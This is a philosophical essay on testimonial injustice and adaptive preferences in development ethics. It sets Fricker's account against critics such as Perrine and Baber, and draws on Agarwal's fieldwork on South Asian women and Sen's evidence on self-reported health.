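# Testimonial injustice when outsiders override people's accounts of their own preferences

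## Epistemic injustice, adaptive preferences and reports about oneself

Epistemic injustice is a wrong that someone suffers as a knower, a person who has knowledge and can pass it on. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007, ch. 1), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described its best-known form, testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker's word too little weight because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Philosophers have since applied the idea to healthcare, education and business. Some critics have also applied it to aid workers, researchers and officials, who sometimes set aside what poor or oppressed people say about their own choices on the ground that hardship has shaped what they want. These critics argue that doing so wrongs the speakers as knowers. Defenders of the practice reply that people do sometimes come to accept bad treatment, and that taking every report of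 contentment at face value would leave the treatment in place.

An argument about food in South Asia shows how hard such judgements are. The economist Amartya Sen thought that women there had absorbed the belief that they deserved less to eat than men. Bina Agarwal, another economist, replied in 1997 that he had misread them. As Khader retells her argument in Drydyk and Keleher's *Routledge Handbook of Development Ethics* (2019), women who seemed to accept a smaller share were eating in secret, or pretending to be possessed by a spirit to get foods they were forbidden. Their show of deference kept the goodwill of husbands on whom they depended. An outsider who already believes that such women think little of themselves will take "a good wife eats last" as further evidence of this, and will discount any explanation that the deference is strategic. But an outsider who simply believed what the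 women said in public would also have misread them.

### Testimonial injustice

In Fricker's account, testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve (a credibility deficit), which wrongs the speaker as a knower.

A credibility deficit occurs when a hearer gives a person's word less weight than it deserves. How much it deserves depends on the evidence that what the speaker says is true, and the hearer has a duty to match her trust to that evidence. Fricker therefore refuses to treat credibility as a good to be distributed fairly, like wealth. Credibility is not scarce, and nobody has a claim to more of it than the evidence supports, so her theory does not ask anyone to believe poor people whatever they say.

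Hearers have to judge speakers quickly, and they use stereotypes to do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* divides this judgement into whether the speaker is competent on the matter and whether she is sincere. A stereotype here is a widely held association between a group and some attribute, and it may be accurate. It becomes a prejudice when the hearer keeps it despite the evidence, typically because of some ill feeling towards the group. The hearer may be unaware of the prejudice and mean no harm. In one of Fricker's examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, a young woman correctly suspects that a man's son was murdered by the son's friend, and the father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition. Fricker allows that he may be well-intentioned, even "benevolently paternal", but still counts him as silencing her. People whose job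 is to help can therefore commit this injustice even when they mean well. Class is one of the identities that such prejudices target, so the theory also applies to poverty.

Fricker's fullest example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, an all-white jury tries Tom Robinson, a young black man, on a charge of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. When the prosecutor asks why he used to do chores for her without pay, Robinson answers that he felt sorry for her. In that courtroom a black man may not pity a white girl, and he loses whatever trust the jurors had begun to feel in him. They convict. Fricker insists that they sincerely disbelieve him, even though the evidence should have convinced them. They reject his account of his own motive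 because they think they know that a man like him could not feel pity for a white girl.

The primary harm of testimonial injustice, according to Fricker, is that the hearer undermines the speaker in a capacity essential to human value, the capacity to give knowledge to others. Secondary harms follow from it, such as a lost job, a conviction, or a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement.

Plenty of credibility deficits involve no such wrong. Suppose, in another of Fricker's examples, that a specialist in ethics looks up a man on the web and finds him listed under medical sciences. When he criticises a theory in her own field, she gives his view less weight than she would give a colleague's. He is in fact an ethicist who happens to work in a medical department. He has suffered a credibility deficit, and on Fricker's view no injustice, since the error was innocent. Her verdict is the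 same if the web search was hopelessly careless: the ethicist has then made a stupid mistake, and a stupid mistake does not insult him as a knower. The wrong needs some "ethical poison" in the hearer's judgement, and Fricker identifies the poison as prejudice. (She grants that this is partly a matter of words, and that others may prefer to call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice.)

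If an interpreter garbles a farmer's answer and the interviewer concludes that he did not understand the question, her mistake is innocent. It is not innocent if she concludes this because she expects villagers to be muddled, and still expects it after a week of clear answers. Fricker illustrates the role of evidence with a case from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community where everyone thinks women are poor at abstract thinking, and he has met nothing to contradict it. His belief is false but not irrational. Once he is at university, studying beside women who are plainly good at abstract thinking, he can keep the belief only out of prejudice. By the same reasoning, an aid worker may be excused in her first month for an assumption that would not be excusable in her tenth year.

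### Whether the wrong requires prejudice

In *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, Timothy Perrine argues, against Fricker, that giving a speaker too little credibility out of prejudice does not always in itself harm them as a knower, and that this harm can occur without prejudice.

Perrine begins with cases in which a hearer is prejudiced but it is doubtful that the speaker is harmed. The hearer may trust the speaker a little less than he should and still believe her. He may disbelieve her but hide it, so that she never finds out. Or she may recognise the prejudice and think less of him, without losing confidence in herself. Perrine finds it clearly plausible that the credibility deficit has harmed her as a giver of knowledge only when she starts to doubt her own competence. If Perrine is right, Fricker's account is wrong to treat this harm as part of every prejudiced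 judgement.

Perrine then argues that people can be harmed without prejudice. A doctor who unknowingly gives a patient a drug he is allergic to harms him without ill will. A company that makes people nearby infertile by discharging chemicals at the permitted level harms them whatever its attitude towards them. Perrine sees no reason why harm to knowers should be different. Yi Li had already argued that speakers with cognitive or psychological impairments can suffer testimonial injustice without prejudice, and Perrine extends this to all speakers. In place of Fricker's account, he proposes that a person suffers testimonial injustice when something interferes, in an important way, with her capacity to give knowledge. Examples would include laws against teaching a group to read, censorship, exclusion from school, and a doctor who never lets patients finish speaking.

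Fricker requires prejudice for testimonial injustice because the wrong would otherwise be "too easy" to commit. Buyers who distrust a used-car salesman are applying a fairly reliable stereotype, and nobody thinks they do him an injustice. Perrine can agree that the salesman has no complaint, because on his account disbelief does not by itself interfere with anyone's capacity to speak.

On that answer, disbelief by itself is never a testimonial injustice. The jurors' refusal to believe Tom Robinson is then not the testimonial injustice, and the theory no longer covers the case that best explains why anyone wanted the concept. Perrine also admits that he has no criterion for which interferences are important. His example of the doctor shows only that one can harm without prejudice, which Fricker need not deny. The patient with the allergy is unlucky, and it would be odd to say that the doctor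 had treated him unjustly. The polluting company is the better analogy, because people do call such conduct unjust without asking about anybody's feelings.

The two accounts differ on institutions. An aid agency's staff may respect the people they interview but use a questionnaire with no room for reasons. On Fricker's account, this is testimonial injustice only if prejudice shaped the questionnaire, but on Perrine's it may be testimonial injustice even without prejudice, if people have no other way to make their reasons known.

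### Going unheard without being disbelieved

People can go unheard even when nobody doubts their word. In what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, a person cannot make an important part of her experience understood because her group has had too little say in forming shared concepts. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left an office job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor there had repeatedly touched her and kissed her against her will. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, the claims officer asked why she had left. She was ashamed and had no name for what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the office refused her claim. Soon afterwards, a group of women who had met to discuss her case and their own settled on the phrase "sexual harassment".

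The claims officer may well have believed everything Wood said. Wood needed a concept for her experience, and more trust would not have supplied one. The wrongs can also occur together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of depression after childbirth before medicine recognised it, when women could not explain their state and husbands and doctors also treated them with suspicion. Philosophers call it contributory injustice when a group has its own concepts but outsiders decline to learn them.

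Testimonial injustice can also occur before anyone has spoken. In its pre-emptive form, the hearer does not ask for a person's account because prejudice makes her answer seem worthless in advance. A survey team commits this injustice if it interviews husbands because it assumes that wives have no opinions about money, but not if it interviews husbands because they happened to be at home, though the survey is just as bad. This form is hard to detect from the outside because there is no rejected statement on record.

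Fricker's last distinction, between informants and sources of information, comes from Edward Craig. As Wanderer recounts in *Varieties of testimonial injustice*, Craig explains how the concept of knowledge might have arisen by imagining a simple community whose members need true beliefs about their surroundings and get some of them from one another. An informant tells you something, while a source of information is merely observed, as when you read a tree's age from its rings. People are both, and there is nothing wrong with concluding that it is raining because a visitor's coat is wet. Fricker claims that testimonial injustice reduces the speaker to a mere source.

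Perrine thinks this misdescribes ordinary disbelief. A hearer who dismisses what someone says usually learns nothing from it, so she is not using the speaker as a source of any kind. To do that, she would need a further belief connecting the assertion with some other fact. Craig imagines a man who always thinks it is a day earlier than it is. He is no informant about the date, but anyone who knows his habit can ask him and add a day. Perrine regards such cases as rare, and he is probably right about everyday conversation, but they are much less rare in the study of poverty. A researcher who hears "I am content with what I have" and writes down "lowered expectations" has such a further belief, a theory of what deprivation does to people, and treats the statement as an effect of deprivation. Fricker's comparison with tree rings therefore fits this researcher better than it fits the jury in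 Alabama.

### What people can say about their own preferences

Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" for cases of "sour grapes", in which a person thinks less of an option she used to value because she can no longer have it. Khader explains that writers on the ethics of development now use the term far more widely, for attitudes and behaviour that seem to result from a lack of options. Their examples include a woman who sees no reason to object when a man earns more for easier work, and a poor person who reports being happy because of life's small comforts. These people may never have wanted anything else, so they need not fit Elster's definition. Circumstances shape nearly all preferences, including whether someone plays the oud or the sitar, so that influence alone doesn't make a preference a problem. In the sense that matters for development, an adaptive preference is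 one that a person forms under deprivation or oppression and that seems to keep her deprived or oppressed.

Calling a preference adaptive contradicts, or at least qualifies, what someone says about herself, and statements about oneself are an unusual kind of testimony. The young woman in *The Talented Mr Ripley* was talking about a murderer, and other people could look for evidence. Henckel (2025), in *You Think You Know Someone*, contrasts her with a trans woman whose brother answers "no, you're not" when she tells him that she is a woman. He denies her knowledge of herself, and Henckel argues that persistent disbelief of this sort does particular damage because it undermines a person's conception of who she is, not just her confidence about some outside fact.

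First-person authority is the presumption that people are better placed than others to say what they themselves think, feel and want. Philosophers disagree about its basis. Talia Bettcher, whom Henckel discusses, treats it as purely ethical and ties it to autonomy. On her view, denial, self-deception and wishful thinking are too common for people to count as experts on their own attitudes, but others still have no right to overrule them. Henckel replies that an expert can be fallible. Someone who has lived with a question for years has more evidence about it than a bystander, and anyone who wants to correct her would need to know her very well and weigh the evidence without prejudice. Henckel's subject is gender, but the argument also applies to other things that people learn about themselves slowly. Ethical authority can survive proof that the speaker is mistaken, whereas authority based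 on having better evidence is lost when someone else's evidence is better.

The strength of the presumption depends on what the person is claiming. A woman who turns down a place on a sewing course and keeps working in her husband's fields might say "I want this", "I chose it for this reason", or "it is good for me". An aid worker who doubts her ought to know which of these claims he doubts.

She has the most authority when she says "I want this". Quassim Cassam, on whom Henckel draws, calls knowledge of one's own passing beliefs and attitudes trivial self-knowledge, and knowing what one wants right now is usually close to that. An outsider has little to go on except what she says and does. Any grounds he has for doubt will mostly concern her sincerity. If her husband is standing beside her, for instance, the sensible response is to ask again when her husband has gone.

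The claim "I chose it for this reason" is more open to error. Cassam counts knowledge of one's reasons as substantial self-knowledge, along with knowledge of one's character and of what makes one happy. He thinks that it takes effort, and sometimes a look at one's own past behaviour. She may say that she stayed for the children's sake when she was afraid of failing. Still, anyone who proposes a different reason needs evidence for that specific reason. A general theory about women in her position does not provide it, just as the jurors could not learn from their general beliefs about black men why Tom Robinson had helped Mayella Ewell.

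She has least authority over "it is good for me", because that depends so much on things outside her, such as what graduates of the course go on to earn, what thirty years of field work does to a back, and ways of living she may never have seen. The aid worker may know more than she does about all of these. But he is unlikely to know more about how her husband and his family would react, and that may decide whether it is good for her, as with Agarwal's women.

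A diagnosis of adaptive preference normally grants the first of these claims, that she wants to stay, and disputes the last, because staying keeps her poor. This may be paternalism, which Khader defines as treating people as though they were not the best judges of their own interests, but it need not involve a credibility deficit if the outsider's evidence about her prospects really is better than hers. The risk of testimonial injustice grows when an outsider who has good evidence that a choice is bad for her concludes that her stated reason cannot be the real one, or that she does not really want what she says she wants. Evidence about wages and backs does not bear on what she wants or why she wants it.

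## The charge that diagnosing adaptive preferences wrongs people as knowers

An outsider can doubt that a choice is good for a woman and still believe what she says about why she made it. Critics of the idea of adaptive preference think that this seldom happens. Once an outsider has decided that hardship shaped what she wants, they say, he gives her reasons less weight too. No single critic makes the whole argument, but their objections fit together into one case:

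1. Outsiders who judge the preferences of poor or oppressed people tend to hold a stereotype of them as passive or unreflective. The philosopher Uma Narayan says this of Western feminists who write about women elsewhere, and Fricker (2023), in *Miranda Fricker: Toward Epistemic Justice*, says something similar about the way outsiders see poor people's diets.
2. Most of the people who theorise about these preferences live far from the people who hold them, so they meet little that would correct the stereotype. The philosopher Alison Jaggar supplies the point about where they live.
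3. A common definition of adaptive preference, as a preference that lacks autonomy, gives the stereotype the standing of a theory. Khader argues that such definitions encourage outsiders to disregard what oppressed people think.
4. Outsiders therefore give people's explanations less weight than they deserve. The cases that support this come from Agarwal (1997), in *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations*, from Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, and from Jenson (2018), in *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*.
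5. Where prejudice about their group is the cause, this is testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

### Stereotypes, distance and definitions

In *Theorizing Non-Ideal Agency*, Ward (2024) reports Narayan's complaint that feminists tend to see women outside familiar Western middle-class settings as either "dupes of patriarchy" or its "prisoners". A hearer who thinks a woman is a dupe, believing what men tell her, will doubt her competence to judge her own life. If the hearer thinks she is a prisoner, who may know better but has no choice, he will doubt that she means what she says. Narayan, borrowing a phrase from Deniz Kandiyoti, prefers to say that women "bargain with patriarchy", meaning that they go along with some of its rules to get on with projects they care about. A woman who is bargaining has reasons, and can usually explain them to someone she trusts.

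Narayan's claim is about a body of writing. Ward traces the habit mainly to white feminist academic circles of the 1980s and 1990s, and adds that philosophers have not entirely given it up.

In a 2023 interview with the anti-poverty organisation ATD Fourth World, Fricker extends the charge to poverty in general. She takes it as a working assumption that every form of social powerlessness carries a risk of epistemic injustice, and infers that if powerlessness attracts prejudice, poor people will probably suffer testimonial injustice. Her example is the common idea that poor people make bad decisions about food because they don't buy fresh vegetables. Someone who has no working refrigerator, whose shifts change too often for her to plan meals and who pays a lot for the energy to cook will end up throwing many of those vegetables away, so processed food may be the sensible purchase.

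So far in the example, the outsider has misread a shopping basket, and nobody has said anything. It becomes a case of discounted testimony when a mother explains about the refrigerator and the shifts and a social worker records her explanation as an excuse. Fricker imagines such a mother talking to an uncomprehending doctor, and counts this as hermeneutical injustice because the doctor lacks the concepts to understand her. A doctor who understood her and still thought she was making excuses would be discounting her word. Either way, as Fricker points out, officials may judge her a negligent mother, which could be disastrous for her dealings with social security.

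Khader, in Drydyk and Keleher, reports Jaggar's observation that most theorists of adaptive preference live in the global North and most of the people they theorise about live in the South. A theorist may therefore mistake a harmless cultural difference for an adaptive preference. This worry does not require relativism, since one can believe that some practices should end without believing that all unfamiliar ones should. Distance also matters because a professor who misjudges a villager's motives can determine what help the village gets, while a villager who misjudges a professor's does the professor little harm. Ward takes up the philosopher Kristie Dotson's warning that a theory with strict criteria for who counts as a knower gives power to those who apply the criteria. Ward thinks the same is true of theories about who has agency, and suspects that development practitioners and scholars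 judge agency especially badly.

Khader objects to a definition of adaptive preferences that many philosophers accept. They hold that a preference is autonomous if the person really endorses it, whatever its content, and that adaptive preferences fail this test. The definition appeals to people who worry about paternalism. If a woman has never reflected on the customs that let her husband beat her, an outsider who questions her acceptance of the beatings can say he is not opposing anything she really wants. But Khader thinks the definition misdescribes people, who often reflect carefully on choices that keep them poor and build those choices into their plans. Lack of reflection is also an unreliable sign that something is wrong, since people can harmlessly choose strawberries over yogurt without thinking about it.

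Under this definition, an outsider who suspects an adaptive preference already suspects that the woman has not thought about her preference, so he will expect her to have no reasons worth hearing. The definition protects him from the charge of paternalism but makes her less credible to him. Khader instead defines adaptive preferences by reference to a basic idea of flourishing, so an outsider who uses her definition need not judge how well anyone has reflected.

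### Agarwal's reply to Sen

Agarwal's dispute with Sen about women and food began in bargaining theory. Economists who use it treat a household as a group of people who all gain by cooperating but disagree over how to share the gains. How well each person does depends largely on her fall-back position, which is how well off she would be if cooperation failed. Sen argued in 1990 that she will also do worse if she attaches little value to her own well-being, and he thought that women in societies such as India's often considered the family's welfare rather than their own. He wrote that severe inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived".

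Agarwal objected to drawing this conclusion from behaviour. A woman who eats last may think the arrangement right, or partly right, or she may be afraid of her husband or see no alternative. Her behaviour looks the same in each case. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what she does when her husband is not looking and what she says where she can speak freely. Agarwal therefore collected field studies by researchers who had interviewed rural women at length or lived among them.

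The studies described many secrets that women kept. In the Bangladeshi villages where Abdullah and Zeidenstein worked, one woman stored rice in another's house so that her husband would not know she had it. Another had a neighbour raise a goat for her. A third ran a small business with her young son and told him to hide the earnings from his father. Women hid savings in holes in the bamboo, in the roof and under piles of cloth. In the north-west of Pakistan, wives secretly sold household grain, which their husbands considered theft and they considered payment for their work. Women who worked with coconut fibre in Sri Lanka hid money in several places, so that after a beating they could give up one hoard and seem to have handed over everything. Women also ate in secret, sometimes at picnics with women friends, and Agarwal had seen women in north India feign spirit possession to get food.

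Women also complained openly to interviewers. One in north India said that women should have fixed hours of work, because she had to cook for the labourers who helped the men in the fields. Another said that women had no money of their own and had to lower their eyes when the men came home. An observer who saw only her lowered eyes might conclude that she felt inferior, but she connected this with having no money. Agarwal wrote that "compliance need not imply complicity".

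Abdullah and Zeidenstein noted that these women usually described what other women had done. That let the women speak without confessing, but it also makes some of the evidence second-hand. A survey that asked each woman whether she hid money from her husband would probably have found very little hiding.

Agarwal also compared women in different circumstances. Among the Khasis of north-east India, inheritance runs through women and husbands move to their wives' homes. Khasi women do not wait for a late husband before eating their evening meal, whereas women in the north-west, who depend much more on men, do. In Bangladesh, more village women were claiming their share of family land, though their mothers had given up their own shares to their brothers. Agarwal suggested that both generations were protecting themselves, because a brother's support had since become worth less. She allowed that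 upbringing also differs between regions, so such comparisons cannot settle the matter.

She did not claim to have refuted Sen completely. She called the evidence limited, and thought it likely that women believed some of the ideas that benefit men, such as that childcare is women's responsibility. Women in richer peasant families, who gained from their husbands' property, insisted on the importance of sons more often than women who worked as labourers. She concluded that women's mistaken beliefs about their own interests explained much less than Sen thought, and that a lack of alternatives explained much more. That changes what an aid agency should do, because women who already know they deserve better gain little from a course in self-esteem compared with an income or a title to land.

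Sen is Indian, so Jaggar's point about North and South does not explain this disagreement. Agarwal, an economist in Delhi, did not share the villagers' circumstances either. The diagnosis changed because researchers had observed women and asked them questions in places where they could answer safely.

### When her word can change nothing

Evidence of hidden savings could count against Sen's view, and did. Some outsiders, though, reason in a way that allows no evidence to count against theirs. In an invented case, a woman works in her husband's fields and has no money of her own. An outsider wants to know whether she prefers this arrangement, in the sense that she would keep it if a paid job were open to her. He starts with a probability of 0.5 that she does. She will say she prefers it with probability 0.9 if she does, and with probability 0.3, out of politeness or fear, if she does not.

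Suppose a woman says she prefers an arrangement, and that 50 of every 100 women in her position do. Of those 50, 45 say they prefer it, as do 15 of the 50 who don't. So 45 of the 60 women who say they prefer it actually do, which makes the probability for any one of them 0.75. She is three times as likely to say she prefers it if she does as if she doesn't. This ratio of three is the likelihood ratio of her statement, and it measures how strong the statement is as evidence.

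Now suppose that the outsider believes, before he meets her, that deprivation teaches women to call themselves content whatever they feel. He puts the probability that she will say she is content at 0.9 whether or not she is, so he expects 45 contented women and 45 discontented ones to say the same thing. The likelihood ratio is one, and his probability that she is content stays at 0.5. On his assumptions, he will learn nothing by asking her again next year or by asking all her neighbours.

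His assumption also makes complaints uninformative. If nine women in ten call themselves content whether they are or not, then one in ten complains whether she is discontented or not. Many outsiders would take a complaint seriously, but to do so consistently they must think that discontented women complain more often than contented ones. A statement of contentment then has to count as some evidence. Suppose contented women never complain and one discontented woman in ten does. If a woman says she is content, the probability that she is rises from 0.5 to about 0.53. That is a small change, but an outsider who believes every complaint and gives statements of contentment no weight has made an error of logic, whatever his attitude to women.

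An outsider may estimate a 0.9 probability that a discontented woman would say she is happy. That estimate may well be correct if her husband is sitting beside her, and setting her answer aside is then good judgement rather than a credibility deficit. But if the true figure is 0.3, she does suffer a credibility deficit. The outsider therefore needs to say where he got his figure. He can defend it if he based it on something about this woman or this interview, but if he based it on a general picture of what poverty does to women, he has assumed what he was supposed to find out.

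He could still learn from her behaviour that he is wrong, unless he explains that away too. If she turns down a paid job, he may say this shows how deep the adaptation goes, and if she takes it, that his programme has begun to undo it. Agarwal's critics could make the same complaint about her. She interprets a sister's gift of land to her brothers, or a mother's habit of eating last, as a way of securing support later in life, and says such conduct fits self-interest as well as it fits altruism. Anyone who treats every sacrifice as strategy cannot believe a woman who says she did it out of love either. Agarwal avoids this problem by granting that both motives may be at work and that it is hard to say in what proportion.

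### Whether forced trade-offs belong in the category

Jenson's master's thesis at Virginia Tech begins with a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. The mother knows what child marriage does to girls and does not think it is good. But she cannot feed her daughter, and she believes the girl will survive only by marrying a man with a steady income. Her preference for the marriage is adaptive by the usual standard, because she forms it under oppression and it seems to perpetuate oppression. Jenson says that most writers, following Khader in particular, would class it as the kind of adaptive preference that results from limited options.

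Jenson thinks that forced trade-offs should not count as adaptive preferences, and would keep the term for psychological traits that lead people to make irrational or uninformed decisions that perpetuate their own oppression. This is partly for a practical reason, since a mother with no food needs a different kind of help from someone with a distorted view of her own worth. Jenson also thinks that including such trade-offs risks testimonial injustice against people with few options. When the mother says that she cannot feed her daughter, she has fully explained why she is arranging the marriage. Using the same label for her and for people who have come to despise themselves encourages hearers to look for a psychological cause behind her explanation.

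Khader can answer that her definition implies no such cause. In Drydyk and Keleher she distinguishes between choices that follow from a distorted sense of value and trade-offs that circumstances force, and she warns against "psychologizing the structural", meaning blaming defects in people for what defects in the world have caused. The disagreement is then about whether outsiders in the field will remember the distinction when the two groups share a name. Jenson's narrower definition also has a drawback, because it makes the term a straightforward verdict of irrationality or ignorance. Anyone an outsider wrongly labels with it therefore loses more credibility than she would under Khader's definition.

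The example is also odd for a theory about people who perpetuate their own deprivation, because the mother is deciding for her daughter. The mother's testimony explains her choice, but nobody in the example asks for the daughter's.

### Doing without the category

Baber goes much further than Jenson. She thinks that adaptive preference exists but is rare, and that nearly all the women philosophers discuss under that name are making the best of bad options. Her argument depends on distinguishing preference from desire. To desire something is, on the usual picture, to feel a pull towards it. To prefer one thing to another, in Baber's sense, is to be disposed to choose it if one had all the relevant information. So a person can prefer something she does not desire. The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, but it still prefers them to mice and jumps for them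 once it can get them.

Baber applies this to women whom Martha Nussbaum interviewed in India. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln and did not protest that men were paid more for lighter work. Nussbaum concluded that Jayamma seemed to have no idea of herself as a person with rights that others could violate. Baber calls this highly speculative because, she says, Nussbaum had never discussed rights or personhood with Jayamma. Jayamma had seen how things went for other women like her and decided not to waste energy being angry. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she expected to beg and sleep on the street if she left. Her expectation was reasonable, but her own family broke with custom and took her in, so she left. In Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women with no reliable clean water began to demand it after a government programme of "consciousness-raising". In Baber's view,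 they had always preferred clean water to dirty and had now learned that they might get it.

Her test is what people do when a better option becomes available. She contrasts the Indian women in Nussbaum's stories, who took their chance to escape, with the bank employees held hostage by robbers in Stockholm in 1973, who did not. One hostage begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and said decades later that a person's values change in such a situation.

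This defends the women's good sense more than their credibility about their own preferences. Because Baber treats preferences as dispositions, she accepts that a person can be mistaken about her own. She also reinterprets surveys in which many women say that a husband may be justified in beating his wife (96 per cent in Rwanda, in one report). Because the question was ambiguous and acceptance was lower among women with more schooling and household wealth, she suspects that many respondents were describing the local rules, not endorsing them. Acceptance in Nigeria fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber may be right, but the same figures fit women who did endorse the rule and then changed their minds. Adopting her reading is also a way of setting aside what respondents said.

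Some women say they themselves have changed. Agarwal quotes women who had joined a group run by BRAC, a development organisation in Bangladesh: "Before our minds were rusty, now they shine." They also said they had not known their rights to rations and medical care, which is the missing information that Baber's account predicts. The remark about rusty minds seems closer to Sen's view. A critic who wants outsiders to believe poor women has to take both remarks seriously.

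The philosopher Dale Dorsey objects to the category, arguing that adaptation does not explain what is wrong with any preference. People adapt harmlessly all the time, as when a runner with bad knees comes to love swimming. If some adapted preferences are a problem, something else must make them so, and an outsider would do better to name it. That would give the person a claim to answer, which the label "adaptive" does not. For example, a woman told that she has underestimated what seamstresses earn can reply that she has asked three of them.

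### Prejudice or ignorance

Only part of the critics' case depends on prejudice. Researchers' distance from the people they study leaves them ignorant, and ignorance is enough to cause bad diagnoses. A definition that ties adaptive preference to a lack of autonomy can lower a woman's credibility even when the researcher respects her. To show that she received less credibility than she deserved, a critic needs evidence, case by case, that her account was sound. Agarwal provided it for some women in South Asia, and events provided it for Vasanti.

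An outsider may believe the stereotype of the passive poor because he has never encountered any other view, in which case he is mistaken. The belief is a prejudice, in the sense of Fricker's 2007 book, only if he keeps it despite contrary evidence. The whole charge depends on how often that happens, which neither Fricker nor Narayan measures.

In her interview she seems more sympathetic to the critics. She says that outsiders' ignorance of life without enough money "prejudices" their perception of poor people and of what poor people say. If she means only that ignorance distorts their perception, her theory is unchanged and the ignorant outsider has merely made a mistake. If she means that this ignorance counts as prejudice, many more aid workers and officials commit testimonial injustice than her book implies.

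One way to look for prejudice is to compare how people respond to the same reason from different speakers. Baber, a professor in San Diego, says that she too would choose beatings over destitution, yet she is unlikely to be diagnosed with an adaptive preference. If an outsider hears the same reason from a colleague and a villager, knows equally little about their lives, and accepts it only from the colleague, his ignorance cannot explain the difference. Scholars of disability make a similar complaint. According to *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018), many disabled people deny that disability is a disadvantage, and others mistrust them.

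Much of the fieldwork that Agarwal cites, including the reports of hidden rice and feigned possession, was in print before Sen published his essay in 1990, so he could have found it. His failure to use it was at most an oversight, and he did not disbelieve any particular woman, since he argued from the absence of protest. An official has a weaker excuse if he has read about the hidden rice and still writes "accepts her position" beside the name of a woman he has not spoken to alone.

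## The case for questioning what deprived people say about their lives

Suppose an official speaks to a deprived woman alone, several times, and she tells him, honestly and without fear, that she is content with her life. Defenders of the idea of adaptive preference say he should believe her but keep investigating her situation. They argue that people who have never had much can be sincerely content with very little, and that when they are, their contentment is no evidence that anyone has treated them fairly.

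### Contentment as a yardstick

Sen made this argument against economists who measured well-being by happiness or satisfied desires. People tend to stop wanting what they cannot get. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score high on such a measure after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Elsewhere he gives the examples of a beggar without hope, a dominated housewife and a man hardened to unemployment, who all suppress their suffering in order to survive.

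A government that used people's reported satisfaction to decide where to spend money would tend to overlook the places it had neglected longest. Suppose it can fund one clinic and asks two villages how they feel about their medical care. One village's clinic closed last year, and people there are furious. The other has never had a clinic, and people there seem unconcerned. The government funds the first village, but people there might be unconcerned too if their clinic had closed forty years ago, because people tend to complain less the longer they are neglected. An employer who used the same measure could cite his workers' good humour as proof that he pays them enough.

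Sen concluded that governments should measure what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly, read and move around. This became known as the capability approach. A nurse can weigh a child without doubting the mother's word, and in the same way governments can reject satisfaction as a measure without wronging anyone as a knower. Sen's argument casts doubt on testimony only when someone uses it to explain away what a particular person has said.

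The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, based her argument on people she had met. One was Jayamma, the brick carrier whose acceptance of unequal pay Baber attributed to good sense. Men at Jayamma's kiln in Kerala also started as carriers but moved on to moulding bricks and loading the kiln, for up to twice the pay. Women never got the chance to learn this work. Baber may be right that Jayamma's silence did not mean she saw nothing wrong in this, but the defenders' point does not depend on what she thought. A labour inspector who checked only for complaints would have passed the kiln, whether the women had never thought of objecting or had decided it was useless.

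*The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) describes women in Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus services. They told Nussbaum that they had not thought this was bad because it was the only way of life they had known. Nussbaum does not think adaptation is always bad. For example, a child who gives up his wish to fly like a bird is better off for it. She says that distinguishing his case from the women's requires an account of what people have a right to expect, and she supplies a list of central capabilities that includes bodily health and bodily integrity.

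Terlazzo doubts that such a list shows people enough respect. She accepts that Nussbaum would force nobody to use the opportunities on it, so people remain free to live by their own convictions. But she argues that a state that adopts the list still refuses to recognise the value of any preference that conflicts with it. This objection is strong when people have considered an item and rejected it for their own reasons, as some ascetics do, but weak against a bus service for women who have never had one.

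### Widows in Singur, patients in Kerala

Claims about adaptation are hard to test because nobody can observe how content a person would have been in a better life. Illness is easier to check, since doctors can examine people and registrars can count deaths, and much of Sen's evidence comes from health.

In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the area around Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen made one comparison from them famous in the 1980s. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier, and concluded that they had come to regard poor health as normal.

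These percentages record what widows and widowers said about their health. They are weak evidence of satisfaction with life, and even as evidence of illness they need context. Girls in Bengal at that time commonly married much older men, and widows seldom remarried, so the widows were probably younger on average than the widowers. Age alone could hardly explain so large a gap. Caution might also have contributed, since a widow who depended on her in-laws' goodwill had reason not to tell a stranger she was ill. That explanation is closer to Agarwal's view of village women than to Sen's.

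Sen's better-known comparison, in *Health* (2002), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, is between Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy in India and the longest life expectancy, about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. People in Bihar had short lives, poor schools and poor medical care, but one of the lowest rates of reported illness. People in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala when rates were compared disease by disease. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy. Sen's explanation was that people with schools and doctors learn which of their symptoms are treatable, while people without them take the same symptoms for a natural part of life.

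Sen made one exception, for feelings of pain. If you feel pain, you have pain, and no observer can sensibly tell you otherwise. His doubt therefore covers a labourer's belief that backs are bound to hurt at his age, but not the labourer's report that his own back hurts.

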